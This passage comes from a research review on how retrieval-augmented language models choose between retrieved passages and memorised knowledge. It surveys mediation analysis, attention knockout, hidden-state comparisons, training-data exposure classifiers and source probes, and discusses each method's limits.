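This is positive only if P is greater than 1/(1 + c). If both mistakes are equally bad, more than half of the warnings have to be correct. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, no more than 45% were, so warnings made the system less accurate about where its claims came from. The main obstacle is that answers from memory are rare. When they make up about 8% of claims, as with Qwen2.5-7B, even a fairly good ranking puts many sound citations near the top.

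A false warning may do less harm than a missed case, since the reader only has to check a citation that turns out to be sound. If a missed case is three times as harmful, flagging is worthwhile as long as at least a quarter of the warnings are correct. With this weighting, flagging reduced the total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and made no difference for the other three models. The reduction was largest for the 14B model because it answered from memory more often; its detector was no better than the others.

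### Tracing a copied answer through Atlas

These scores use only the model's output probabilities. Its internal activations might contain more information about which source it used.

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied Atlas, a model whose developers trained the generator together with its retriever. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through one component. They kept only facts that Atlas could answer correctly both with and without a passage, so memory was always available. Then they replaced the answer in the passage with a false one and measured

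Y = log [P(false answer) / P(true answer)]

The total effect of the edit is Y with the edited passage minus Y with the original. A component's indirect effect is how much Y rises when the researchers patch its activation from the edited run into the original run. Van Dort and Heuss used this technique to study citations.

Suppose the original passage names Stockholm as the capital of Sweden, and the model gives "Stockholm" a probability of 0.80 and "Milan" 0.01. Replacing "Stockholm" with "Milan" in the passage changes these probabilities to 0.02 and 0.95. Y, the natural log of Milan's probability divided by Stockholm's, rises from −4.38 to 3.86, a total effect of 8.24. If copying one activation from the edited run into the original run makes the two answers equally likely, Y becomes 0. The indirect effect is then 4.38, so slightly more than half of the total effect can pass through that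 component.

Atlas mostly copied the false answer. Most of the effect came from the activations at the answer's tokens in the passage, and almost none came from those at other positions. Farahani and Johansson then studied what makes Atlas copy. They added noise to the passage's subject ("Sweden") or to the words for the relation ("capital of"), and measured how much restoring the clean activations increased copying. The subject and the relation mattered about equally, mainly in the earlier layers, and the answer's tokens mattered more in later ones. The researchers conclude that Atlas first determines whether the passage is relevant and then copies from it.

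Individual examples suggest that the judgement of relevance can be crude. These are all answers to the question "What is the capital of Sweden?"

| Passage | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden. | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan has been the capital since 1634. | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. | Stockholm | 0.64 |

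The second passage doesn't say that Milan is a capital, but the model copied "Milan" from it with the most confidence. The word "Sweden" seems to have been enough to prompt the copying, much as matching countries in the question and the document led Llama-3.1-8B to cite the document.

Most of the passages were single sentences built from templates, though passages from Atlas's own retriever gave similar results. Atlas also learned during training to use retrieved text, and Farahani and Johansson do not know whether a general-purpose model given passages in its prompt works the same way.

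### Blocking the route from the question

In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) tested two such models, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in. They had GPT-4 write a short context for each prompt that contained the correct answer once. Unlike the substitution experiments, this study therefore covers cases where the passage agrees with what the model may have memorized.

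Their first method was causal tracing, a form of mediation analysis. It adds noise to part of the prompt, restores one clean activation and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Earlier work had found that models without a context recall facts largely through the layers that process the last token of the subject, here "Space Needle". On 50 of the prompts, restoring activations at that token in LLaMA-2 raised the answer's probability by about 0.2 without a context but by only 0.04 with one. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account from the same group, reports that adding a context reduced this effect even more, about tenfold for LLaMA-2 and 35-fold for Phi-2.

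However, the comparison is uneven. The researchers added noise only to the subject when there was no context, but to both the subject and the entire context when there was one. A single restored activation then had to undo much more damage, so some of the fall may come from the extra noise rather than from less use of memory.

The second method, attention knockout, stops one position in the text from drawing on another. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the question, the answer's probability fell by less than 5% when the model had a context. They contrast this with falls of 20% in LLaMA-2 and 25% in Phi-2. In a figure caption, Wadhwa and colleagues attribute these larger falls to blocking the answer's tokens in the context, whereas Ghosh and colleagues attribute them to blocking the subject when there is no context.

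Both papers conclude that models take a "shortcut" through the context and make minimal use of memory. The knockout results fit this, but they would also fit a model that could use either source. If either source is enough, blocking one has little effect, just as deleting one of two passages with the same date leaves the answer unchanged. The subject's name may also have appeared in the context, where it could have triggered recall without the question. If the larger drops in probability come from blocking the answer in the context, the model kept at least three quarters of the answer's probability without attending directly to the word it was supposedly copying.

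### Hidden states with and without a passage

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion with newer models. They prompted Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B with no document, a relevant one, a misleading one or a random one, and recorded the hidden state (the vector of activations in a given layer) at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer.

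Relevant documents barely changed the final hidden state compared with using no document, while random ones changed it a lot. In the later layers, the states with relevant documents became more like those with no document. Yeh and Li infer that relevant documents mostly confirm information already in the model's parametric memory, and that later layers increasingly rely on that memory.

Their accuracy figures, however, suggest that a small shift in the hidden state doesn't mean the model made little use of the document. They divided the questions into easy ones, which the model could answer without a document, and hard ones, which it could not. Relevant documents shifted the hidden state only slightly for both. But Gemma3-27B answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly with a relevant document, and by definition it had answered none of them correctly without one. The document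 must have supplied or prompted most of those answers.

The largest shifts in hidden states seem to reflect whether the model is about to answer or decline. With a random document, Gemma3-27B declined to answer 97.6% of even the easy questions. The version without instruction training declined only 3.8%, and its hidden states hardly shifted. Yeh and Li examined the states mainly by plotting them along the two directions of greatest variation. In these plots, the large difference between answering and declining could hide the smaller one between copying and recalling.

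Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, address directly the case in which a model could have read or recalled the same text. They compare the hidden state with the passage, h_c, and without it, h_0, and at each layer compute

s = ⟨h_c − h_0, v⟩

Here v is the direction in which these differences vary most, so s measures how far the passage moves the state along that direction. A simple classifier uses s from several layers to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

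The researchers tested nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 250 short Wikipedia passages each. AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best methods based on the probability of the passage's text. Adding features of the generated text made almost no difference, so the useful information was in the hidden states.

Yu and colleagues state that their method does not establish the source of any single output. A model that saw a passage in training may be able to recall the answer, but it may still read it from the prompt. A model that never saw the passage may also recall the answer if it learned the fact elsewhere. For example, it might know the lighthouse's date from an old guidebook without having seen the harbour history.

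It also isn't certain that the classifier detects exposure to the passages, because it might respond partly to their age. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, but the models came out in 2024 and probably trained on many of the later articles as well. A control that matched the passages by topic changed the results little, but it would not have removed differences in age.

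On another benchmark, MIMIR, the method did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the seen and unseen passages coming from different kinds of source. But such a difference would normally make the two groups easier to separate, and the method worked well on a collection of books that they say was divided in a similar way. The failure therefore raises more doubt about the Wikipedia result than they acknowledge.

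### Probes trained without a conflict

A more direct approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, on answers whose source is already known. Earlier probes were trained on prompts that conflict with what the model has learned. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) labels each answer by whether it follows the prompt or what the model learned. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) also uses such prompts, and trains probes to predict the source before the model answers. A probe trained this way might learn to recognise how a model resolves conflicts, which would be of little use when there is no conflict.

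In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoided conflicts between memory and the passage by making only one available at a time. They first tested whether a model could name a person, place or other entity without help. If it could, they removed the name from a Wikipedia passage and had the model supply it from memory; otherwise, they left the name in the passage for the model to read.

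Their linear probe classified whether an answer came from memory or the passage with an F1 score of about 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token, and up to 0.96 at the end of the name. It also did better than the earlier conflict-trained probe on that probe's own kind of test, scoring 0.77 to 0.81 compared with 0.64 to 0.76.

Brink and colleagues then applied the probe to questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage. The probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage. This is some of the most relevant evidence on what models do when memory and passage agree, but nobody knows the right label for those answers.

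A probe could score well just by detecting whether the answer appears in the prompt, because the answer was in the passage in every training example labelled as contextual and missing from it in every example labelled as memory. To test this, Brink and colleagues placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage, where it offered no evidence. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, close to chance. The linear probe therefore detects more than the answer's presence, but the answer's presence clearly affects the result. Classifiers given only the passage text, without the hidden states, scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the two kinds of passage also differed in wording.

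### Information that a model contains but may not use

Even a perfect probe would show only that the hidden states contain information about the source. The model might not use that information when it chooses an answer. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this by changing how authoritative a false statement sounded. One prompt said that the grass is definitely purple, and another called this an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B gave the false colour about 90% of the time after confident statements and 14% after rumours.

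The researchers found a direction in the activations that distinguished the two kinds of prompt. They swapped the activation values along it between matching prompts, so that the model processed a rumour with the value from a confident statement and vice versa. On average, a swap moved the answers 34% of the way towards those for the other kind of prompt in Qwen2.5-7B, 28% in Llama-3.1-8B and 15% in OLMo-2-7B. The paper reports these results as 68%, 56% and 30% because it adds together the effects of swapping each way. Swaps along random directions did almost nothing, so the information along this direction does influence which source the model follows.

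The result was different for questions about states and countries. A direction learned from one of these subjects identified the authority of statements about the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But changing the activations along it at any single layer shifted the answers by at most 3.8 percentage points. Shih and colleagues did not try changing several layers at once in this test, although that had worked better for colours. Still, source probes could also find directions that predict the source almost perfectly but have very little effect on the answer.

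Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed activations to switch models between copying from the context and recalling from memory. They could induce copying by intervening at various places in the input, but restoring recall was less reliable and depended on intervening at the answer's tokens in the context. *Memory vs. Context?* adds that the combined effect of several interventions isn't necessarily the sum of their separate effects, so testing components one at a time may not reveal what determines whether a model copies or recalls.

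### When memory and passage agree

When a passage contradicts the answer a model would give from memory, the model usually follows the passage. Abbas and colleagues' models did so in at least 84% of the cases with a clear result, and Atlas did so on most facts it could have answered from memory. Yeh and Li's emphasis on memory is consistent with this, because their relevant documents generally supported the correct answer. On easy questions, memory and the document supported the same answer, so the document could change little.

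But a conflict shows only which source the model follows when the passage and its memory disagree. Suppose a model first recalls the year from memory, then replaces it with the passage's year only if the two differ. It would give the same answers before and after an edit as a model that uses only the passage.

Memory and the passage may also both contribute to the same answer, as Li, Chen and Tong's work on attention heads suggests. In that case, "1874" would have no single source, just as it would have none if two identical passages both contained it.

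Researchers could test for this by adapting the paired removals that Jain and Vedam used for passages. They would keep the correct passage in the prompt and block the model's access to the answer in it, its recall of the fact, or both. If the model still gave the answer under either block alone but not under both, either source would have been enough. Recall is hard to block cleanly because a fact may reach the answer by several routes and the passage itself can prompt the model to remember it.
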